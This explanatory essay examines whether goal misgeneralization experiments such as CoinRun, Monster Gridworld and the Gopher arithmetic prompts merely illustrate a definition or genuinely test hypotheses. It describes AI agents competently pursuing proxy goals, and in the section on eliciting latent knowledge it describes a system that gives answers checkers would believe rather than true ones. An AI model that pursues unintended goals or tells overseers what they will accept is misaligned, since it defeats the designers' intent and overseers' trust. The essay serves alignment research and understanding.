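# Are goal misgeneralization results unsurprising by construction?

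## What are goal misgeneralization experiments, and why might their results seem unsurprising?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning system that has learned to do a task well keeps its skills in situations unlike those in its training, but uses them for something other than what its designers wanted. The definition has stayed fairly stable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) still describes an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals in unfamiliar situations.

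Since 2021, researchers have deliberately produced goal misgeneralization, mostly with small agents in video games and grid mazes. In a typical experiment, two goals call for the same behaviour during training, so an agent achieves both or neither. The experimenters then test the agent where the goals call for different behaviour and observe which one it pursues. In the published demonstrations, the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

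Readers may naturally object that these results were predictable. Whether that objection is fair depends on what happens in training and what the experimenters wanted to show.

### Learning from reward

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. A program (the agent) acts in an environment such as a game, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Through trial and error, the training method adjusts the agent to collect more total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output. The designers don't write the rule themselves and influence it only through the reward and the situations they train on.

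The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue and what they reward in training. A proxy goal is a different goal that also earns high reward in training, because pursuing it usually achieves the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal because a mouse that goes there will find the cheese nearly every time.

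During training, the mouse may occasionally meet a maze where the cheese isn't in the corner. Such a maze is a distinguishing situation. Heading for the corner earns less reward there than heading for the cheese, so training pushes against the proxy. If training contains no such maze, the two goals are perfectly correlated and earn the same reward in every training situation.

The training distribution is the range of situations used in training and how often each kind occurs. A situation unlike those in training is out of distribution. In the basic experiments, the agent has stopped learning before the test, so a bad test score cannot correct its behavior.

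Researchers use the term underspecification when several behaviours fit the training data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's weights that both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random values the weights start from. A number called the random seed fixes these chance elements, so two runs that differ only in their seeds may produce different policies. The result also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

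People have inductive biases too. Many people asked to continue the series 1, 2, 4 will say 8, because they see doubling. But 7 fits just as well if the steps grow by one each time, so their choice of 8 comes from habits they already had.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game similar to Sonic the Hedgehog but simpler, as a test for learning agents. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms, any of which can kill it, to collect a single coin.

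A program generates the levels. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the collection of games used in the later experiments, the program varies the number and type of platform sections, the position of the crates, and the position and type of the obstacles. Without this variety, an agent could memorize a sequence of moves for one level and learn no skill that it could use in a new situation.

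Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The agent worked from the pixels on the screen. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, as in the unmodified game.

The training method multiplies a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. A coin that the agent reaches after 200 steps is therefore worth 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 8.2. In training, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end of the level arrive at the same place, so they get the same score if they take the same number of steps.

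For the test, the experimenters moved the coin to a random reachable position in each level. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ran by the coin and continued to the end of the level, where there was nothing to collect. Sometimes it picked up the coin by running into it on the way. Shah and colleagues later repeated the demonstration, and their companion website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, has videos of an agent that dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end of the level and then earns nothing before time runs out.

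Koch and colleagues use the word "goal" in a deliberately weak sense, based on the philosophical idea of the intentional stance. In this sense, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it will do. We can predict this agent's behaviour well by assuming that it is going to the end of the level, but badly by assuming that it is going for the coin. The network need not contain anything like a stored statement of the goal. An agent that acts at random has no goal under this definition, because assuming one would not help to predict its behaviour.

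Agents can also fail out of distribution through capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or acts aimlessly, and so pursues no goal well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by changing the contrast of the picture that the CoinRun agent receives. Shah and colleagues show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization in a single agent. It must visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, and it has learned to do so by following a partner that knows the order. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and collected one penalty after another. Its score ended far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random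 would usually have scored 0 or 1. Koch and colleagues conclude that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Shah and colleagues define a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent has the abilities that the intended goal would require in the new situation.

Goal misgeneralization is different from reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent earns a high score by doing something unwanted. In CoinRun, the designers correctly rewarded the agent for collecting coins, and the agent scored badly by that measure in the test.

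### Where the experiments came from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raised the worry before the experiments were run. It considered networks that carry out their own search for ways to achieve some objective. That objective could agree with the reward throughout training and diverge from it later. The paper named the task of making the two match "inner alignment". It used "outer alignment" for the task of writing a reward that matches what people want.

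One of Hubinger and colleagues' toy examples is close to a design for the CoinRun experiment. An agent learns to find the doors in a set of mazes where all the doors happen to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. They did not run the experiment, but they wrote that in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail altogether.

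Later in 2019, Hubinger published a list of possible experiments in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. One is to train an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, test it where those goals differ, and look for cases in which it competently pursues a proxy. Hubinger wanted to learn which proxies agents tend to pick up in which circumstances, and also thought a clear demonstration could "help in making the case for inner alignment being a real issue". The first purpose requires an experiment whose outcome is uncertain, but a vivid example is enough for the second.

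A team at AI Safety Camp, a program for people who want to try AI safety research, took up the work in 2021. The team members were Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey, who was on another team at the camp, thought of the CoinRun demonstration. The camp's account, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, gives the project's main goal as providing "explicit empirical demonstrations" of the failure. At that stage the team called it an objective robustness failure, meaning that the agent's capabilities carried over to the new situation but its objective did not.

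The team stated its aims most plainly in a June 2021 forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's name on the forum). They hoped to convince the wider machine learning community, especially people who study how systems cope with unfamiliar data, that such problems exist. They added that the problems "may already seem obvious" to many readers of the forum. They wanted an example as memorable as the CoastRunners clip, in which an agent in a boat-racing game circles and hits targets for points instead of finishing the race. That clip had become a standard illustration of a badly chosen reward, and the team wanted one for cases where the reward is fine. They also hoped others would study the failure in more complex and realistic environments.

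So the authors themselves expected alignment researchers to find the result unsurprising. They wrote mainly for people who had not yet thought about the problem or who doubted that a real network would behave this way.

The final version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It adopted the new term "goal misgeneralization", proposed by Rohin Shah, to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and because Shah's group at DeepMind was about to use it for the same phenomenon.

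### The criticism

In its strongest form, the criticism is that the experiment illustrates what "goal misgeneralization" means but tests no hypothesis. In every training level the coin was at the end of the level, so the rewards never favoured reaching one over the other. On this view, an agent that runs to the end has learned the task its trainers set, and to call this a mistake is to judge it by a goal that the trainers intended but did not build into the rewards. The experimenters also knew which proxy was available and picked the one test that would expose it. Since training data that fits two goals equally well can lead to either, neither result would have contradicted any belief about how networks learn.

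Nobody seems to have written a paper to press this point, and the clearest written versions of it come from the experimenters, as concessions. Koch and colleagues grant that it "may seem unreasonable" to expect the agent to single out the coin when training gave it no way to do so, though they hold that this is exactly what makes the problem hard. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they "deliberately designed" many of their examples to display the failure. Such examples show that the failure can happen but, as Shah and colleagues also acknowledge, reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

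There are two main replies. The first is that even when two goals fit the training data equally well, an experiment can show which one an agent learns and whether it still prefers the proxy when the tie is no longer exact. Koch and colleagues also tested an inexact tie by placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, which made the failure rarer. The second reply is that the same ambiguity also arises when nobody has designed it. The forum discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, which accompanied the work of Shah and colleagues, reports that the examples found "in the wild" had needed "no coaxing at all". These include the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres.

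## What does a perfect correlation guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A perfect correlation between two goals guarantees only that the reward does not favor a policy that pursues one over a policy that pursues the other. The agent may still end up with the right goal, the wrong goal or no recognizable goal, and an example small enough to work out by hand shows why.

### Four policies in a corridor

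In a simple example, an agent and a coin are in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step the agent sees its own position and the coin's, then moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays put. Moving into a wall leaves it in the same cell. The game ends when the agent reaches the coin or after six steps. A coin reached after *n* steps is worth 0.9ⁿ. In every training game the agent starts in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 5. The designer wants the agent to get the coin.

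Here are four policies that training might produce:

- The coin-seeker steps towards the coin.
- The right-goer always steps right.
- The memorized sequence is "right, right, right, stop", whatever the agent sees.
- The right-or-random policy steps right in the states that came up in training (coin in cell 5, agent in cell 2, 3 or 4). In any other state it steps left or right with equal chance.

In training, all four step right three times and collect the coin on the third step, so each earns 0.9³, or 0.729. No policy can do better, since the coin is three cells away. No amount of further training would produce a difference in reward between the four.

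They come apart once the designer moves things around:

| Policy | Coin moves (start 2, coin 1) | Start moves (start 1, coin 5) | Both move (start 4, coin 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | Coin after 1 step | Coin after 4 steps | Coin after 2 steps |
| Right-goer | Ends in cell 5, no coin | Coin after 4 steps | Ends in cell 5, no coin |
| Memorized sequence | Ends in cell 5, no coin | Stops in cell 4, no coin | Ends in cell 5, no coin |
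| Right-or-random | Coin in 69% of games | Coin in 88% of games | Coin in 48% of games |

(The 88%, for example, comes about as follows. From cell 1 the right-or-random policy has an even chance at each step of moving to cell 2, where it is back on familiar ground and needs three more steps. To arrive within six steps it must leave cell 1 in the first three, and the chance of that is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8.)

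Only the right-goer shows goal misgeneralization. It gets to the right-hand end from any starting cell, so its skill carries over, but it walks away from a coin on its left. The memorized sequence and the right-or-random policy fail in ways that have nothing to do with a wrong goal. One stops a cell short of the coin when the start moves, and the other wanders. (It does find the coin fairly often, but only because the corridor is so short.)

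Moving only the coin doesn't distinguish the policy that goes right from the memorized sequence, because both still end up in cell 5. An experimenter who ran no other test might attribute a goal to the memorized sequence. Moving the start reveals the difference, as do the varied obstacles in CoinRun.

An agent can also collect the coin without seeking it. If the start is in cell 1 and the coin is in cell 3, the right-goer picks up the coin after two steps, exactly as the coin-seeker does. The same problem arises in the full game. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the usual way, and it collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that merely cycled through three rightward moves collected the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the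 small difference. When they watched the agent play, they saw it pass the coin and carry on to the right, and in one level it jumped endlessly against the end wall.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the same kinds of outcome for a policy that has learned to solve a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. When the start and goal move, the policy may go to the goal's old location, behave at random away from the path it memorized, or find the goal wherever it is. Langosco and colleagues generated example paths of each kind in a small grid and computed the probability that each came from a goal-directed agent rather than from a rule that optimizes nothing. The probability was 0.9999 for both the path to the goal's old location and the path to the goal itself, and about 0.07 for the path with random behaviour. The calculation therefore separates purposeful behaviour from aimless behaviour,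 but identifying the right purpose also requires knowing what the designer wanted.

### The general form

The corridor is an example of the underspecification that Shah and colleagues describe, in which two settings of a network's weights both do well in training and then behave differently. Their account covers any kind of learning system and uses a scoring function *s* to measure performance on the training data. It does not involve goals at this point, so the two settings could be the coin-seeker and the right-goer, or the coin-seeker and the memorized sequence.

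*Goal* misgeneralization also requires that the agent be able to do what *s* rewards. Shah and colleagues count an agent as able to do a task if a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. So the agent that goes right meets this requirement only if a little further tuning would get it to walk left to a coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a matching result for reinforcement learning. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. If all training levels are non-distinguishing, at least one of the policies that earn the highest possible training reward pursues the proxy perfectly in new levels and does badly by the intended goal. If a proxy-seeker can lose more than C in reward in each of a share β of the new levels, this policy's average shortfall is more than β × C. Better optimization does not fix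 this, because the policy already has the top training score. But the theorem only establishes that such a policy exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they show the failure is possible and do not model inductive bias. In the corridor, the coin-seeker is also among the top-scoring policies.

The missing information can be as little as one bit. Armstrong and colleagues let a proprietary algorithm called ACE explore 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, without reward. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then choose between two pictures, one typical of each candidate. After that single bit of feedback and some further training on the chosen candidate, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that received no feedback and pursued the average of the two candidates collected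 it in 65.42%. One bit was enough only because ACE had already narrowed the possibilities to two, which it could do because it had seen levels where they differ. Playing more of the original training levels could not have supplied that bit.

The same gap has an older name in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent and tries to work out what reward it is pursuing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why the observer may not find a unique answer:

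- Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can be different ways of writing the same incentives. An agent that gets 10 for a coin behaves just like one that gets 1, in every possible environment. No observation will separate the two, and it doesn't matter.
- Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observed behaviour is the best possible under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. An observer who saw only the corridor's training games could not tell whether the agent was after the coin or cell 5.

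Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments can remove experimental unidentifiability with a few experiments. In the corridor, one game with the coin in cell 1 would distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks cell 5.

Langosco and colleagues call their problem analogous to the one in inverse reinforcement learning, which is a useful but limited comparison. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has a reward and the observer lacks information about it. In a CoinRun experiment, the designer has the reward, and the agent's training lacks the situations that would reveal it. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent acts optimally for some reward in every environment. The coin-seeker and the right-goer fit that assumption. The memorized sequence fits it only trivially, because an agent with no preferences may do anything. The analogy therefore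 leaves out the possibility that the agent breaks down.

### Why "may" is not "will"

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the most formal version of the argument. Their main question is whether any training can guarantee that an AI system honestly reports what it believes, including about matters that its developers can't check. On the way to an answer they prove a general lemma about goal misgeneralization, which rests on three assumptions:

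1. Throughout training, the training reward and some other goal have exactly the same set of best policies.
2. In some new situation, every policy that is best for the other goal does very badly by the training reward.
3. The training method may produce any agent that acts optimally throughout training.

Under these assumptions, the training method may produce an agent that goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that pursues the other goal perfectly in all situations. The two goals share their best policies in training, so this agent acts optimally by the training reward there, and the training method may produce it. The agent does very badly in the situation where the goals diverge.

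The corridor meets the first two assumptions, with cell 5 as the other goal. From cell 2, reaching the coin and reaching cell 5 both require going right. When the coin is in cell 1, every policy that is best for reaching cell 5 earns no reward.

The third assumption is the only source of the uncertainty expressed by "may" in the conclusion. Friedl and colleagues explain "may" partly in terms of what people know, so a training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. If developers knew that a method reliably favoured coins, the method would violate the assumption and the lemma would not apply. The impossibility in the paper's title is therefore the impossibility of a guarantee. A training method could fall under the lemma and still produce the intended agent every time anyone ran it.

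The third assumption also allows more policies than the lemma uses. The memorized sequence and the right-or-random policy act optimally throughout the corridor's training, so an indifferent method may also produce them. The agent in the proof is competent in new situations because Friedl and colleagues chose a competent one.

Their application to honesty has the same structure. Suppose people check an AI system's answers during training and never make a mistake. The system then earns the same reward whether it gives true answers or the answers the checkers would believe. These two policies first give different answers on a question the checkers would get wrong, and flawless feedback before then cannot guarantee which policy the system has learned.

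Langosco and colleagues had earlier named two conditions they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust abilities, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test. They call these conditions "by no means sufficient", since an agent could still learn the intended goal when both are met.

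The memorized sequence can survive training in the corridor as described because the corridor doesn't meet the diversity condition. If training games started from each of cells 1 to 4, the memorized sequence would fall short from cell 1 and lose reward. A right-or-random policy could still survive by learning to go right from cell 1 as well, and it could still move randomly as soon as the coin moved. This kind of diversity therefore makes a competent failure more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

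Langosco and colleagues regard both conditions as weak because almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They therefore expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias. By the same reasoning, they concede that their own experiments, CoinRun and the mazes, leave open which feature earns the reward, and that this makes goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" if the training method's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour.

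That sentence supports much of the critic's case, but it is conditional. The experimenters made the coin and the end of the level fit the training reward equally well, but they did not design the biases that led the network to favour the end of the level. Had those biases favoured coins, the same levels would have produced a coin-seeker. "Unavoidable" is also a little strong, because a network biased towards wandering in unfamiliar states would also fail to match the intended behaviour, but through a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

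### Failure by whose standard?

So far, the intended goal has been to reach the coin. Suppose instead that the designer wanted the agent to reach cell 5 and put a coin there only to mark the spot. Training would be identical and could produce the same four policies. But the right-goer would now be the success, while the coin-seeker, which turns left when the coin moves to cell 1, would be competently pursuing a proxy. Whether the same network is a failure or a success depends on what the designer intended, so it is fair to ask whether the experiments have found anything wrong with the network.

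The word "misgeneralization" is also disputed. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares (2023) finds it misleading because it suggests an agent that had the right concept and extended it badly. His example is primates that become clever enough to invent condoms. Natural selection had shaped them by how well they passed on their genes, but they never really had a concept of genetic fitness to misgeneralize. A commenter called Joe complained that the word suggests "too strong an idea of some natural correct generalization", which bears more directly on the symmetry between coin and cell. Joe tentatively preferred "malgeneralization", for a result that is unwelcome without being incorrect, but worried that people would take it as short for malicious generalization.

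Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the word "misgeneralization" in the same discussion. He treats "generalization" as a neutral description. An agent gets rewards in some situations and then acts in others, and whatever it does there is how it generalized. The "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, just as a programmer might say her software did the wrong thing when it didn't do what she intended.

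This answers Soares but accepts the symmetry, because the verdict would reverse if she had planned something different. The formal definitions offer a firmer standard, the training reward. Langosco and colleagues define the intended objective as the reward the agent was trained to maximize, and Shah and colleagues use the scoring function to define the intended goal. OpenAI, which created CoinRun, describes the goal of each level as collecting the coin at the end. That description mentions both the coin and the end, but the game gives a reward only for the coin. This rule applies wherever the coin is, including in levels the agent has never seen, so running past the coin is a failure.

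Abdel Sadek and colleagues also treat the two goals differently. They ask whether training in a level discourages pursuing the proxy at the expense of the intended goal, but not the reverse. In a corridor with the coin in cell 3, where the game continues after the agent picks up the coin, every policy that heads straight from cell 2 to cell 5 collects the coin as fast as possible, so a coin reward never discourages heading for cell 5. If the goals were swapped, the same level would distinguish them. Taking the coin and turning back is as good as any policy at collecting coins, but a reward for reaching cell 5 would discourage it.

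The appeal to the training reward succeeds if "training reward" means the rule the designers wrote, but not if it means the rewards the agent received, which were the same for both goals. The designers could have written a program that rewarded reaching the right-hand end. In every training level it would have given the same reward at the same moment, so no agent could have told the two programs apart. Yet if designers who hoped for coins had written that program, an agent that ran to the end would score highly by the written reward, and the usual definitions would call the result reward misspecification instead of goal misgeneralization. The classification would change even though the network and its training history were the same. The rule does give a reason to call CoinRun's result a failure, but that reason doesn't come from anything the agent experienced.

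In other cases, even the rule does not determine which behavior is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The reward was for yellow lines, and the test levels had none, so they call the agent's preference for the gem goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". That preference can be judged only by what the designers wanted but did not state. The symmetry objection therefore holds in full, because a designer who cared about yellow things would see nothing wrong.

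Such cases may be common outside games. One of the CoinRun paper's co-authors conceded in the comments on Soares's post that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the situations used in training. Another commenter noted that many training objectives make no sense outside the kind of data people defined them for. For example, a system trained to predict the next word of a human text has no correct answer when no human wrote the text. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels have a reliable reward, but acknowledge that in practice designers may get the reward wrong in precisely those rare situations.

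### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says a CoinRun agent "was bound to learn the wrong goal" could be making any of five claims. Only the first nearly follows from the design of the levels.

1. *The failure can happen.* A policy that pursues the proxy earns the highest possible training reward, so the reward cannot rule it out. It remains possible that real training never arrives at such a policy.
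2. *The failure will happen here.* This depends on the inductive bias of the network and its training method, and perhaps on the random seed. The theorem and the lemma leave both open.
3. *The failure will be competent.* The agent's abilities have to survive the change of situation. A tie between two goals is equally compatible with an agent that gets stuck.
4. *The failure will take this particular direction.* CoinRun's levels end at a wall, so a competent agent could have learned to head for the wall, for the place where the coin used to be, or simply to the right. All of these fit the training rewards.
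5. *The failure is common in practice.* This depends on how often real training leaves goals tied and on what networks then do.

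## Do the experiments test a hypothesis or illustrate a definition?

The experiments do both, depending on the claim. An experimenter who wants to demonstrate that something can happen is free to set up conditions that produce it, but an experiment tests a claim only if the result had a real chance of coming out differently. One CoinRun experiment can be a good test of whether a failure can happen without testing whether it is common.

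### What makes a result a test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this idea under the name of severe testing. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data are evidence for a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. A reading of 37 °C from a stuck thermometer agrees with the claim that a patient has no fever, but the thermometer would have shown 37 °C even if she had one. Mayo comes closest to the criticism of CoinRun in an earlier text, *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), where she says that people aren't taking evidence seriously if they are bound to find agreement with a hypothesis even when it is false.

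The experiment tests the claim that a network trained on a correct reward can competently pursue the wrong goal. If the claim were false, real networks would either go to the coin whenever it was moved or stop acting competently, and no arrangement of the training levels could have produced an agent that dodged the saws and ran on to the end. The experiment would have exposed the error, so the claim passes a severe test. The mathematical results on tied goals could not settle this, because they don't determine what real training produces.

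The CoinRun result is consistent with the claim that goal misgeneralization is common in practice, but barely supports it. The experimenters made two goals earn the same reward in training, so the agent would have run to the end of the level even if such ties were rare in real training and goal misgeneralization were therefore uncommon.

Mayo discusses a similar case. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it isn't strong evidence for the rival claim that 90% of swans are white, because it leaves nearly every other percentage open too. Similarly, the CoinRun agent refutes "a correct reward always produces the right goal" but leaves open every failure rate above zero.

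Severe testing also poses a problem for the critic. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard, who said that any hypothesis has a rival that fits the data perfectly, namely that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". Someone who watches the agent run to the end and then says it was bound to do so offers such a rival. If the agent had gone for the coin, the same person could have said that agents naturally learn to seek whatever is rewarded. Before anyone had run such an experiment, Hubinger and colleagues did not commit to one outcome for their maze with red doors.

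### A worked example with invented numbers

Probabilities make the contrast easier to see. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader is 30% confident in each of two claims:

- Goal misgeneralization is common in practice.
- Agents favour position over object. That is, when a place and a thing predict the reward equally well, networks like the CoinRun agent usually learn to go to the place.

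The reader then learns that the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. How much the reader's confidence in each claim should change depends on how much more likely this result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Claim | Chance of the result if true | Chance of the result if false | Ratio | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in practice | 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 30% | 32% |
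| Position over object | 80% | 20% | 4 | 30% | 63% |

(For the claim about position, the starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, and 1.71 ÷ 2.71 is 63%.)

The experimental result is almost as likely if goal misgeneralization is rare in practice as if it is common. Its frequency depends largely on how often real training rewards two goals equally, and here the experimenters set up the training to do that. The result is still slightly more likely if the failure is common, since networks that readily learn proxies would fail more often both inside the game and outside it. The probability of the result depends much more on whether networks tend to learn position over object, because the experimenters didn't determine which of the two the network would learn.

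A reader who was already 95% sure that networks prefer positions would end up about 99% sure. The result would not surprise that reader, but the likelihood ratio is still 4, and the same result would change a less certain reader's belief much more. Criticism of goal misgeneralization experiments tends to confuse the complaint that a result was expected with the complaint that it provides no evidence.

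### Where only a definition is at stake

The grid calculation by Langosco and colleagues, described earlier, does check a definition, and they present it that way. Under their formal definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths look more like those of an agent pursuing some goal than those of a "device", a fixed rule that optimizes nothing. They used the paths in the grid to see whether this definition gives sensible results.

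No network produced these paths. Langosco and colleagues fixed one start square and one goal square, and drew a new random start and a new random goal for every path. They then generated four kinds of path by recipe:

- **Normal success:** the shortest route from the random start to the fixed goal, where the fixed goal is also the true one.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the shortest route from the random start to the fixed goal, although the true goal is now the random square.
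- **Capability failure:** 50 random steps from the random start, unless the path crosses the shortest route between the fixed start and the fixed goal, in which case it follows that route to the end.
- **Robust success:** the shortest route from the random start to the random goal, which is the true one.

The recipes for normal success and goal misgeneralization differ only in which square counts as the true goal. Langosco and colleagues wrote the recipe for misgeneralization to match what their trained maze agents had done.

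The probabilities given earlier show that the formula sorted the paths correctly. A badly built formula could have failed this check, for example by finding a purpose in the random steps, so the experiment does test the formula. It can't show that networks misgeneralize, because the misgeneralization was produced by a recipe. The set-up also made the formula's task easier. The list of goals an agent might have included every accessible square, so the old goal was always on it, and a device could detect only what kind of cell lay directly ahead. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to say in advance which goals are likely. The case that the CoinRun agent has a wrong goal therefore rests on its behaviour in the game, not on this formula.

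An appendix by Shah and colleagues contains an even purer illustration. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it her past choices, and the assistant looks for weights on cost, stops and night travel that would explain them. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, since she dislikes all three. The assistant "happens to learn" 1, −5 and 2, as though she enjoyed expensive night flights. In one of her past choices, Alice took a direct night flight costing 7 units over a night flight costing 4 with one stop. The two flights score −10 and −12 under her weights and 9 and 1 under the assistant's, so both sets of weights explain her choice. The assistant later books the worst flight on offer. The example makes the definition clear, but Shah and colleagues chose the assistant's weights themselves, which nobody did for the CoinRun agent.

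### What the experimenters concede

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their general account of goal misgeneralization "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal or the proxy. It implies only that both are possible. So no single result can show that the account has passed what Mayo calls a severe test, because an agent that went for the coin would have fit the account equally well.

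They add that inductive biases will usually make one of the two goals much more likely. A theory of those biases could incorrectly predict the result of a particular experiment, so an experiment could test it.

Every training set has features that never vary, like the position of the coin. Along with their concession about frequency, Shah and colleagues say they would like someone to vary such features at test time and estimate what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. They also suggest studying how the failure changes as systems get bigger. Either study could produce evidence against worrying about goal misgeneralization, which a designed example can't do. The fraction would still depend on which features the researchers thought of varying.

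### "So of course it fails"

A commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, comes closest to an outside critic. The commenter objected that in one example the environment suddenly changes and the agent has no way to learn from the change, "So of course it fails." The commenter also regarded the examples as failures of capability and did not find them any more convincing as signs of rebellious or deceptive AI. The commenter did not mention two goals that fit the training equally well.

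The forum discussion of the CoinRun work was even friendlier, and neither Rohin Shah nor Jacob Hilton complained that the result was a foregone conclusion. Under the announcement by jbkjr and Langosco, Shah wrote that he was glad the experiments "have finally been run". Hilton, who had worked on the collection of games that includes CoinRun, had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

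"Of course" is also hard to reconcile with how Shah's team made its examples. The post describes the process from memory and warns that some details are probably wrong. For Monster Gridworld, the team knew from the start which failure it wanted. The agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against the monsters that chase it. Shields would matter a great deal in short training games, where monsters are nearly always present. In longer games the agent should focus on apples, but the team expected it to keep hoarding shields.

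At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. The agent also moved somewhat randomly instead of planning sensible routes, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning helped little. The team thinks placing fewer of them fixed this. The fairly clean result in the paper appeared only after quite a lot of such adjustment.

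The team wanted a second game to show the same failure in an agent that never stops learning. They couldn't find a training method that worked, and the agent usually didn't even learn to collect shields. Eventually they replaced collecting shields with the simpler task of chopping trees, and the agent began to learn.

These false starts show that letting the agent earn reward by pursuing a proxy is not enough to produce goal misgeneralization. The agent may find another way to earn the reward, as it did by running away, or it may never become competent enough for its behaviour to reveal a goal. A critic can fairly reply that the team kept changing the game until it got the failure it wanted.

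### The question nobody needed to ask

For one example, the team reasoned that a system whose task requires gathering information might come to value doing so for its own sake. They turned this idea into an arithmetic exercise, which "worked immediately", without adjustment.

Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3. Every sample expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer was supposed to ask for their values and then give the answer. The ten samples took the place of training, and Gopher's weights did not change. Shah and colleagues then gave it expressions with zero to three unknowns.

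Several rules fit the ten samples perfectly, and they part ways as soon as the number of unknowns changes:

| Rule | Questions with 0 unknowns | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for what is unknown (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for what is unknown, but always at least one question | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher behaved correctly when there were one or three unknown variables, but it asked needless questions when there were none, even though the prompt also told it in words to give the value once it knew all the variables. For example, given 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was, and after hearing that 6 was 6, it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

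The Gopher experiment is closer to a test than the "of course" objection implies. Gopher could have ignored the misleading pattern and answered 8 immediately. It could also have copied the samples more literally and asked two questions every time, but its behaviour with one unknown rules that out. The team also had its idea before it saw the result.

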